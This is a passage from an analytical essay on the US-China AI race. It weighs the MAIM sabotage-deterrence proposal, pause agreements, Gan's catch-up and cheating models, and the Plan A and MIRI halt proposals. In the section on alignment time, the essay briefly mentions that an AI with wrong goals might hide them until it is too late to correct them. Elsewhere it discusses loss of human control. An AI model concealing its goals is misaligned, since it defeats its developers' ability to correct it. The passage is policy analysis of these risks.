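China could also respond by invading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's best AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, since China has been spending heavily on its own chip factories. This looks doubtful in the short run, because those factories still produce little and the United States would keep the chips it already has. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall only as those chips aged and Chinese output grew. Export controls do reduce the harm an invasion would cause to Chinese AI, though, since a country that can't buy Taiwan's best chips loses less if the factories stop.

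### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They hope the threat of attack can create stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which should deter it from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

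Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) consider it partly a description of the current situation, because large AI projects are already fairly easy to spy on and damage. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* reverses the roles to make the rival's reasoning easier for Americans to accept. It asks readers to suppose that Beijing has taken the lead and is about to build AI that improves itself.

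*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research without people. It gives the example of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if that sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival would have reason to intervene whether or not it expected the leader to keep control of the AI, because a leader in control could dominate everyone else and an uncontrolled AI might endanger everyone.

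The threat escalates from espionage to covert sabotage that slows or spoils a model's training. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply come next, followed by physical attacks on the same sites. The last step is wider conflict, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They also suggest ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments should tell one another in advance what would provoke each step, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for something larger. They should also build big AI data centres far from cities and allow inspections to help rivals tell a data centre running a recursion from one running chatbots. Eventually AI inspectors might examine a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets.

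They also recommend that countries agree not to protect their AI projects too well. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could protect a large AI project anyway. They expect an underground data centre to take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the total cost to reach several hundred billion dollars.

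They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that as AI makes countries richer, relations will improve enough for the major powers to supervise a slow recursion together and share the benefits.

### What chips are for under MAIM

MAIM comes with policies on nonproliferation and competitiveness. Together, these two policies give chips a different purpose than they have in Amodei's or Aschenbrenner's plans.

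Nonproliferation targets terrorists and small hostile states, which are harder to deter than great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, officials would check that chips were where their owners said they were, and smuggled chips could detect their location and shut down. AI companies would secure their models against well-funded terrorist groups, but not against the best foreign intelligence services. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out a superpower would take years of extreme effort and drive away the Chinese citizens who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies.

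They give up that level of secrecy and so accept a much shorter lead, perhaps a year instead of 20 months at an 11-to-one compute ratio.

Having more chips than a rival does matter in the competitiveness part of the proposal, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend on the quality of its AI and the number of chips it has to run it. They therefore want Western governments to keep export controls and subsidise chip factories at home, partly as insurance against losing access to Taiwan's. In this scheme, a compute lead brings a bigger economy and stronger armed forces, but a country that used it to seek sole control of superintelligence would become a target for sabotage by all the others.

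These policies are in tension. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", yet export controls on China are an attempt to create one. They could reply that MAIM is meant to deter recursions, not ordinary leads. But the two are hard to separate, because a larger advantage in chips would make the leader's recursion faster and give rivals less time to react.

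### Whether a rival would have time

For sabotage to work, a rival has to detect the recursion, decide to act and carry out the attack before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. Let D, C and A be the times these three steps take, and let W be the time from the first visible signs to a decisive capability. MAIM requires

D + C + A < W

Suppose the rival takes three months to decide and act. That is fast for a government considering an attack on a nuclear power, but possible if it has prepared the attack in advance. The table shows how long the rival would have left, depending on how much the leader's software had improved before the rival noticed. It assumes that each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before, in line with the central estimates above, and that the leader's advantage becomes decisive at the end of takeoff.

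| Improvement before the rival notices | Time left in an 18-month takeoff | Time left in a three-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 3 months |
| 8-fold | 8 months | 6 weeks |
| 64-fold | 3.5 months | 2.5 weeks |
| 1,000-fold | 5 weeks | 6 days |

In an 18-month takeoff, the rival could miss a 64-fold improvement and still have just enough time to respond, but in a three-month takeoff it would have to notice on the first day. A government that expected so little warning would have to either give up on sabotage or attack on suspicion, before any recursion had begun.

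David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most projections put it at "months to years" and that this would leave plenty of time. An 18-month recursion would, but their range also includes three months. They added that if a recursion proved too fast, countries could choose an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. That would allow more time but put the line closer to what AI companies already do.

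W could also be longer than the takeoff. If the leader needed two years to turn its AI's designs into weapons, a rival could attack the factories during that time. But by then the AI itself would be much harder to stop, because it could help defend the leader's networks and the leader could keep copies of it in many places. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, makes a related point about MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack.

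### What a rival could see

Detection might take longest of all. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too much on things that are easy to see, such as chips and data centres. Better algorithms can matter as much, and spies may miss them. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them.

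Arnold worries that a country could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence. Or it might miss a new AI model design that had brought China close. If each side also thinks the other may attack at any sign of progress, each has a reason to attack first.

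A recursion could be particularly hard to see from outside. Laboratories already use much of their compute for experiments, so if AI systems started choosing the experiments instead of people, the data centres' electricity use could stay the same. To detect it, a rival would probably need a spy inside the company, access to its communications, or inspections.

Arnold thinks Chinese intelligence has an easier task than American intelligence, because security at Western laboratories is lax and China's government can watch its own people and companies more closely. MAIM may therefore constrain the United States, which is ahead, more reliably than it would constrain China. But spies who can see whether a laboratory has started a recursion can probably steal its methods too, and if China could copy them, the American lead would shrink without any sabotage.

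Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say the danger comes from building superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They think inspections would reduce the danger, but that countries will not accept inspections without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage provides. They are right that rivals would be suspicious even without MAIM, but a false alarm does more damage when both governments have already prepared attacks and announced that they will use them. MAIM could therefore increase the danger until inspections are in place.

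### Where to draw the line

Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps. If the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, no single step may seem worth a war. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They also doubted that governments would be confident enough about AI's military value to act.

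Hendrycks and Khoja respond that full automation of AI research is a usable red line, and that vague red lines can work too. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive the attack would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks between governments fail to make a red line clear, a state can show where it is through early, limited sabotage.

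The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because most countries gain nothing by approaching the red line around power grids. AI companies do gain each time they automate a little more of their research, and competition pushes them to continue. They would keep moving towards a vague red line even if no government intended to cross it.

Mazarr goes further and doubts that there will be a clear threshold at all. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, and thinks many of its benefits will take years to reach factories and armies. If so, no single moment would offer either country total dominance. He admits that leaders might still attack if they believed such a moment was coming, but sees little sign of that belief in Washington or Beijing.

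MAIM therefore suits only a middle range of takeoff speeds. If takeoff is as gradual as Mazarr expects, rivals can keep up and have little reason for sabotage. If it lasts three months or less, they probably can't respond in time. A takeoff of a year or two would frighten them but still leave them time to act.

Wildeford and Delaney argued that neither country might ever gain an overwhelming advantage, because China was only about six months behind. But a commenter on their article pointed out that accelerating progress can turn even a short lag into a gap large enough to provoke sabotage.

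### Whether sabotage would stop the leader

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the best AI still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide or bury. They also think powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

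How much compute a rival would have to destroy depends on whether it wants to shorten the American lead or remove it. At present rates of progress, destroying half of American compute would cut the lead implied by the seven-to-one ratio from nine and a half months to about six. To remove the lead entirely, China would have to destroy about six-sevenths of American compute, and RAND's objection is convincing against an attack on that scale.

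This argument is less convincing against an attempt to interrupt a single project. A laboratory that loses three months' work loses three months of its lead if its rival keeps working. An attacker might cause that delay by hitting a few well-chosen targets. But several American companies are close to the frontier, so another could take the lead, and the attacker might have to interrupt them all repeatedly.

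Even reliable sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues argue that a country loses much the same thing whether it stops its own AI project or a rival destroys it. If so, it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Abecassis makes a similar argument. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful because the leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose slower methods. If the leader ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

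Those are reasons to expect sabotage to delay a leader more than deter it. To deter a determined leader, sabotage would have to harm it more than giving up the recursion would. The leader might, for instance, also lose the data centres that run its ordinary AI services. But more damaging attacks are more likely to start a war.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected that, China's threat to attack would not deter them.

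Whether sabotage makes sense for China depends partly on how likely its leaders think American domination is. As a rough illustration, suppose they think domination would be a tenth as bad as nuclear war. They put the chance of domination at 40% if they do nothing, and believe sabotage would halve it. They should then attack only if doing so adds less than two percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If they put the chance of domination at only 5%, the limit falls to a quarter of a point. Covert sabotage might stay within the two-point limit, but bombing American data centres very probably would not.

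Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what is at stake. They argue that a bid for total dominance is the real act of aggression, and that rivals who sabotage it are defending themselves. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so that comparison is weak evidence of whether China would attack the United States.

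The Iran comparison also shows how much MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction work, including certainty about who had attacked and an arsenal that could survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, since countries would sabotage a dangerous project before it succeeded instead of retaliating afterwards. Mazarr sees that as the main problem. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM depends on countries being ready to strike first. He, Rehman and Mueller warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

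Hendrycks and Khoja have a fair answer to part of this, which is that countries will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare cyberattacks whatever the policy is called, so the alternative to MAIM may be the same threats with less communication. This is a good argument for discussing red lines and allowing inspections, but a weaker one for leaving data centres exposed, because a country that protected them would have less to fear from a rival acting on a false alarm.

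### Alternatives to mutual sabotage

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. Each would also make its power grids, networks and AI industry harder to damage, partly by spreading out and hiding important sites. Neither would need to win a race, so having a large compute lead would matter less than avoiding a large deficit.

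Some of these measures conflict. Hiding data centres makes them harder to attack but also harder for a worried rival to watch. More importantly, the plan depends on Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress. If one country could go from automated research to dominance within a year, a promise not to interfere would protect whichever country went first, and its rival would have a strong reason to break that promise. Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar strategy but try to avoid depending on a forecast by preparing for whatever course AI takes.

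The United States could also refuse to accept the standoff. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and make its progress hard for outsiders to judge. This would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. They call the strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The strategy would also worsen the problem Katzke and Futerman identified, because China would know that its chance to interfere was disappearing.

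### What the threat does to the value of a lead

If MAIM works, it limits the value of a compute lead. The leader can still use its extra chips to run more AI workers, earn more money and equip its armed forces, but it can't use them to gain sole control of superintelligence, because its rivals would stop it first. This removes most of the lead's value for someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects that value to come mainly from dominance, but little of it for someone who wants the lead for Sullivan's broader reasons.

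The cap holds only while rivals can see a recursion and interrupt it in time. They probably could in an 18-month takeoff, if they had prepared and were willing to risk escalation, but probably not in a three-month one, so a leader in the faster takeoff might keep its chance of dominance. But a rival that expected such a short takeoff would have to act earlier and on worse evidence. A bigger compute lead could then make its owner less safe, by shortening the warning time and convincing the rival that it could not win the race.

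A lead also gives a country bargaining power. A country that could start a recursion first can offer to wait in return for inspections, limits on its rival's projects or a say in how AI develops. The rival can offer not to sabotage the leader's project. Amodei also wants to bargain from a lead, but he imagines a coalition so strong that its adversaries eventually give up competing. Under MAIM, the weaker side can still wreck the leader's project, so it can demand a share of the benefits rather than just accept the leader's terms.

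How much the leader can ask for depends on how long it would stay ahead. If China would have the same capability in six months anyway, it has little reason to concede much in exchange for American restraint. A two-year lead would let the United States ask for more, but it would also frighten China more. The best time to make such a deal is probably before recursive self-improvement is possible, while the leader still has something to offer and its rival does not yet feel that it has to attack.

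## Using a lead to buy time for safety

A country that doesn't want to dominate anyone might still want a lead. It could pause at the most dangerous stage of AI development, do more safety research, and resume before its rival caught up. Aschenbrenner describes this as the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. How long the leader could pause depends on how the rival has been keeping up.

### Two years or two months

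In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would give a country time for safety work that a two-month lead would not. He expects an intelligence explosion to raise new problems in controlling AI systems much smarter than people. To solve them, the leader might have to delay for six months in the middle of the explosion, or move much of its compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. He thinks a country only two months ahead would do neither, for fear of being overtaken.

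Anthropic similarly argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. This is one of its reasons for wanting a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Six months may be far too little time to solve alignment. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said alignment would probably take more than a year. An AI system that has learned the wrong goals might hide them until it is too late to correct them, so developers can't rely on testing and fixing as they go. They might also have to stop several times and redo their training runs. He doubts that people working without AI help could solve the problem in a decade, but thinks a huge workforce of trustworthy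 AIs doing the research might solve it in a few years. If he is right, even Aschenbrenner's two years may not be enough. A lead is worth most for safety if the work takes between a few months and a couple of years.

### Whether a leader would slow down

A lead makes a pause possible, but the leader still has to choose to pause. Kokotajlo thinks Americans are more likely than the Chinese leadership to worry about losing control of AI, but he expects that being ahead will persuade them that the situation is fine and they should keep going. Aschenbrenner's own argument gives a leader another reason to hurry, because a country that expects superintelligence to protect it from its rivals will want to build it as soon as possible.

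American companies also race one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, the takeoff from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, it would take 69 months. If only one laboratory slows to that pace, the others slow part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under the common rule.

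A longer lead over China does not solve this problem, because an American laboratory that paused could lose its customers to other American laboratories well before a Chinese one caught up. The government would probably have to impose the pause, but so far it has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

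### How long a pause could last

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is roughly the present gap, so the estimate assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their current pace even with nobody ahead to learn from.

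Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why they would probably slow down. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that the follower closes each month through spillover. The follower then advances at the speed

a + δG

If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Spillover is strong while the gap is wide and fades as the follower runs out of things to copy. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research.

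Suppose a follower is six months behind, has been keeping pace with the leader, and gets four-fifths of its progress from spillover. Then δ is about 13% a month. If the leader halts, the follower closes about 70% of the gap in six months and takes another six months to close the rest. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in the first six months.

The 12 months are an assumption. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project had already estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a halted frontier. Gan chose a and δ to fit both this estimate and a six-month lag. In his full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, this fit implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from spillover.

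It also makes the follower very weak on its own. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so a laboratory could reach that speed with less than 2% of the leader's compute, and China has far more than that. At a seven-to-one ratio of compute, China's own research would run at about 38% of the leader's speed, and Gan's alternative cases suggest that the pause could then last about eight months. At two to one, the ratio the AI Futures Project expects if China merges its projects, the pause could last six months. A compute lead therefore allows time for a pause, but the present lead may allow less than a year.

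The United States could lengthen the pause by leaking less or by further restricting China's chips. In Gan's full model, halving spillover adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3. Halving spillover adds more because it takes effect at the start of the pause, when spillover provides most of the follower's progress. Halving growth in research capacity doesn't slow the follower's research at first, and slows it by only about 30% after a year.

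That comparison makes secrecy look better than it is, because the two measures are not equally drastic. In the simple formula, when a pause lasts twice as long as the lag, halving the follower's own research speed and halving spillover each add a little over four months. But research speed scales with the square root of compute, so halving it means taking away three-quarters of the follower's research compute. Gan does not estimate how hard it would be to cut compute or spillover by these amounts.

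The leader could also slow down without stopping. The follower can't pass the leader by copying it, so in Gan's calibration the leader stays ahead if it puts at least 0.86% of its compute into capability research. But the 69-month pace that would best suit the three American laboratories uses only 0.06%, so a foreign rival would overtake them in under 14 months.

Kokotajlo suggests a much milder rule that would require AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20%, instead of perhaps half, for research and training. In Gan's model, cutting the share for capability research from 50% to 20% lengthens an 18-month takeoff to about 23.5 months. Kokotajlo thinks China would gain little ground because its laboratories copy so much from American ones. He considers an American slowdown the most effective way to slow China, which makes sense only if spillover matters as much as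 Gan's calibration implies.

### How much risk a pause removes

Gan estimates the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control, during takeoff. The table gives his results for two lengths of takeoff.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
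| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% | 10% |

If the leader pauses alone, the risk falls from 80% to 29% in the shorter takeoff, but only from 87% to 49% in the longer one. Gan assumes the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in both cases, so the leader can't pause longer when takeoff is slower. But the rest of the dangerous period lasts longer, and so does the time the follower spends running AI systems it has done less to make safe. On these assumptions, a lead can reduce risk more in the faster takeoff. Even a 36-month takeoff is far from gradual, so the model doesn't show how much a pause would help if takeoff lasted decades.

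The pause helps mainly because the leader uses its spare compute for safety research. In Gan's model, an ordinary year of safety research makes every later AI system 64% less dangerous. During the pause, the leader moves the half of its compute that it had used for capability research into safety, and a year of that makes later systems almost 90% less dangerous. If it used the spare compute to serve customers and did no safety research, the risk would still be 71%.

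When the leader slows down also matters. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on the risk that each company may run in any month, for example 1%. Gan finds that such a cap lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% when he ignores the follower, but raises the total risk from 80% to 97% when the follower is racing. The cap slows the leader near the end of takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous systems. In the 18-month takeoff, the best time for a leader to pause is at the start.

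All these figures are illustrative. The AI Futures Project judged that the risk is 75% at full speed and that strict regulation would reduce it to 40%, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match that reduction. In an earlier paper, Gan also tried lower starting risks. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a 12-month pause cuts it to 10%. If it is 5%, at the low end of the median answers in surveys, the pause cuts it to about 2%, a reduction of three percentage points instead of 35.

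The results depend even more on what happens after one country finishes. The table assumes that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from its rival's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop or secure it. If the rival's AI remains dangerous until the rival also finishes, a pause by the leader reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. A leader able to neutralise a nuclear-armed rival's AI project would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage. So the safety argument for a lead is more closely tied to the argument about dominance than Aschenbrenner's talk of cashing in suggests.

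A leader without that power could still help by making the rival's AI safer. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The true rate may be lower, since Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a pause would fall from 94% to 47%. A leader that pauses should therefore share its safety research and keep its other methods secret, although the two are not always easy to separate.

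### Pausing together

If both countries pause, they can wait longer than the follower would need to catch up. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a 12-month joint pause gives a risk of 27%, barely lower than if the leader pauses alone. The benefit of a joint pause comes from being able to extend it to two or three years.

The most detailed proposal for such a pause is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

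Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the agreement would work between governments that don't trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and track down existing ones through sales records and the power use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would then move these chips to data centres where each side's auditors could inspect the other's work. Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s, and pause when AI matched the best human experts. They would keep those systems in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment.

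Plan A would also make laboratories publish their research, which could remove much of the reason for companies to race. In Gan's model, competing laboratories slow to the jointly best pace if each one's discoveries reach all the others at once. Foreign laboratories would learn from the publications too, which fits Plan A's aim of letting other countries catch up. Kokotajlo fears that if they don't catch up, a few chief executives, or one president, could control the only advanced AI.

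China has a reason to sign because the deal would let it catch up, replacing a race it is losing with an enforced tie. The United States would have to give up its lead, and Kokotajlo thinks it may be the harder of the two to persuade. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a shared danger does not settle disputes about relative power, such as who keeps the technological lead and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

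### How long an agreement could hold

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty of this kind would collapse because, if a lead of a few months is decisive, either side could gain everything by secretly restarting. He contrasts this with arms control in the 1980s, when both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons and neither could overwhelm the other with a crash programme.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* studies the same problem. During a joint pause, the gap in capability stays fixed, but both countries keep adding compute, which doubles every six months in his calibration. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's paused capability level. If it restarted after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time.

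Gan then asks when both countries would keep to the agreement. In his example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than complying if the chance of detection in time is at least 32%. Reaching that chance takes little monitoring if inspectors have 12 months to find a violation. With less time, they have to work faster, which costs more.

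Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, both reach that limit when the response time falls to 6.9 months, nearly 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost would let the agreement last almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If both countries also promised to do equal amounts of safety research, verified by inspectors, cooperation would become more valuable and the agreement could last about 25 months instead of 19, still short of Plan A's five-year pause.

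Gan had no evidence for the values he gave to survival and control, so the dates mean little by themselves. The game also assumes milder risks than his model of takeoff. When he uses the model's risks, the threat to restart isn't believable at first, because racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat. The agreement then holds only from about month six to month ten. A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat but is poor protection against a government that cheats anyway, which would succeed about two times in three.

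Cheating could also achieve less than it does in the game. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the beginning of a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish takeoff first. The follower would gain only if it could use its temporary lead for something decisive. If a lead has to be large to be decisive, agreements are much sturdier than Aschenbrenner thinks.

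### Letting rivals catch up

The leader has less time to respond when its rival has similar compute. At the start of a pause, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the cost Gan assumes, so the agreement could not begin, but it could at half that cost.

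If the two are equal in capability as well, whichever one cheats pulls ahead immediately. How long the agreement lasts then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of progress at full speed is enough, no agreement holds at the assumed cost of monitoring. If it takes 12 months of progress, the agreement lasts about a year.

Plan A would bring China closer to the United States in compute and capability. By Gan's reasoning, this would make cheating harder to respond to, because the United States would have less time to react. But catching up would also raise what China gains from the agreement, and so reduce its temptation to cheat. In Gan's game, if the United States expected 60% of the control after a race instead of half, the agreement would last less than three months, because China would gain less from complying.

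Kokotajlo recognises that accumulated compute would make any breakdown of the deal faster. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the chips its rival has added since the deal. America's new data centres would be in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that an attack on them would be less likely to start a war. The chips would also need regular permission from the other country to keep working. If this succeeded, both countries would return to the compute they had when they signed, and would again have more time to respond to a violation.

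Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that governments would go as far as destroying data centres after a violation. Under Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government might have only hours to detect the violation and decide to destroy the data centres. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

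China would have another reason to hesitate. By 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but it would have only a tenth as much if both countries destroyed their new chips and went back to the old ones they had kept in storage.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which countries stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Compute would then no longer shorten the time available to respond to a violation. But software is easier to steal than a data centre, and more efficient AI systems may reason in ways that people can't read. Forethought's main argument for starting this way is that governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. It also worries that if Plan A collapsed, China would be in a much better position to win the race than it is today.

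Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made such a deal less likely, mainly because they have led to smuggling. If China's government doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove to the United States that it has no secret project, even if it wants to. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

### Giving up the lead

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement that would stop AI development earlier than Plan A would, possibly for decades. They accept that it would sacrifice the American lead. They think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that nobody knows how long alignment will take. If alignment takes decades, a lead that provides six or twelve months has little value for safety.

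The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 used. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. The United States and China would lead the coalition but would need other countries to join, because a pause by those two alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

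AI capabilities would keep improving under a limit on training compute alone. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, after five years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken 243 times as much compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better algorithms too. They expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Plan A would instead require laboratories to publish their research.

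The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would keep a country that cheated further from superintelligence than Plan A, which pauses only when AI already matches the best experts. But it would leave existing chips in use, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country might then abandon the agreement and advance quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to keep today's AI services running and make the agreement easier to accept.

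They also wanted the halt to come before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Once AI can do that work, someone breaking the agreement can use it to find better algorithms without a large training run, so governments would have to control how companies run AI as well as how they train it. AI already does a sizeable share of Anthropic's research, so an agreement that began now would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

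## What a lead is worth if progress is gradual

If AI takes many years to go from human level to far beyond it, the leader may never get so far ahead that its rivals can no longer respond. They get each new capability some months after the leader does. Suppose the leading country builds an AI system that designs better batteries, and its rival has an equivalent one seven months later. If the system stays useful for 20 years, the leader is the only one to have it for about 3% of that time. In a one-year takeoff, a seven-month lead would last for more than half of the takeoff.

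Slower progress would probably make the lead longer in months. Effective compute has recently grown about 12-fold a year, and at that pace the seven-to-one American advantage in chips should be worth nine and a half months. If growth fell to threefold a year, the same advantage would be worth about 21 months. But the leader would be no further ahead in capability, and the rival would have longer to prepare.

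Defenders would also have more time to repair their systems. Developers can fix some flaws within weeks, as Firefox's did with the help of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but other repairs are slow. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. Replacing encryption throughout a country's banks, ministries and armed forces takes years. Most of them could finish in time if attackers' AI improved over a decade, but not if it made the same progress in six months.

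### Adoption and production

When a capability stays useful for years, a country can gain more by adopting it quickly than by inventing it first. Suppose the leader has a new model seven months before its rival, but takes five years to adopt the model in its factories and offices, while the rival takes three. The rival finishes 17 months before the leader.

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, gives the example of the American armed forces, which can take over a year to certify a supplier and its model. That is longer than the entire American lead, which the article puts at two to three months and government testers measured at four to eight months in 2026.

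China may be better placed for this kind of contest. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, education and government, and are not aiming for AGI. He expects American robotics companies to struggle to match the scale of Chinese production, because China already has the suppliers. According to The Cipher Brief, China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and builds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

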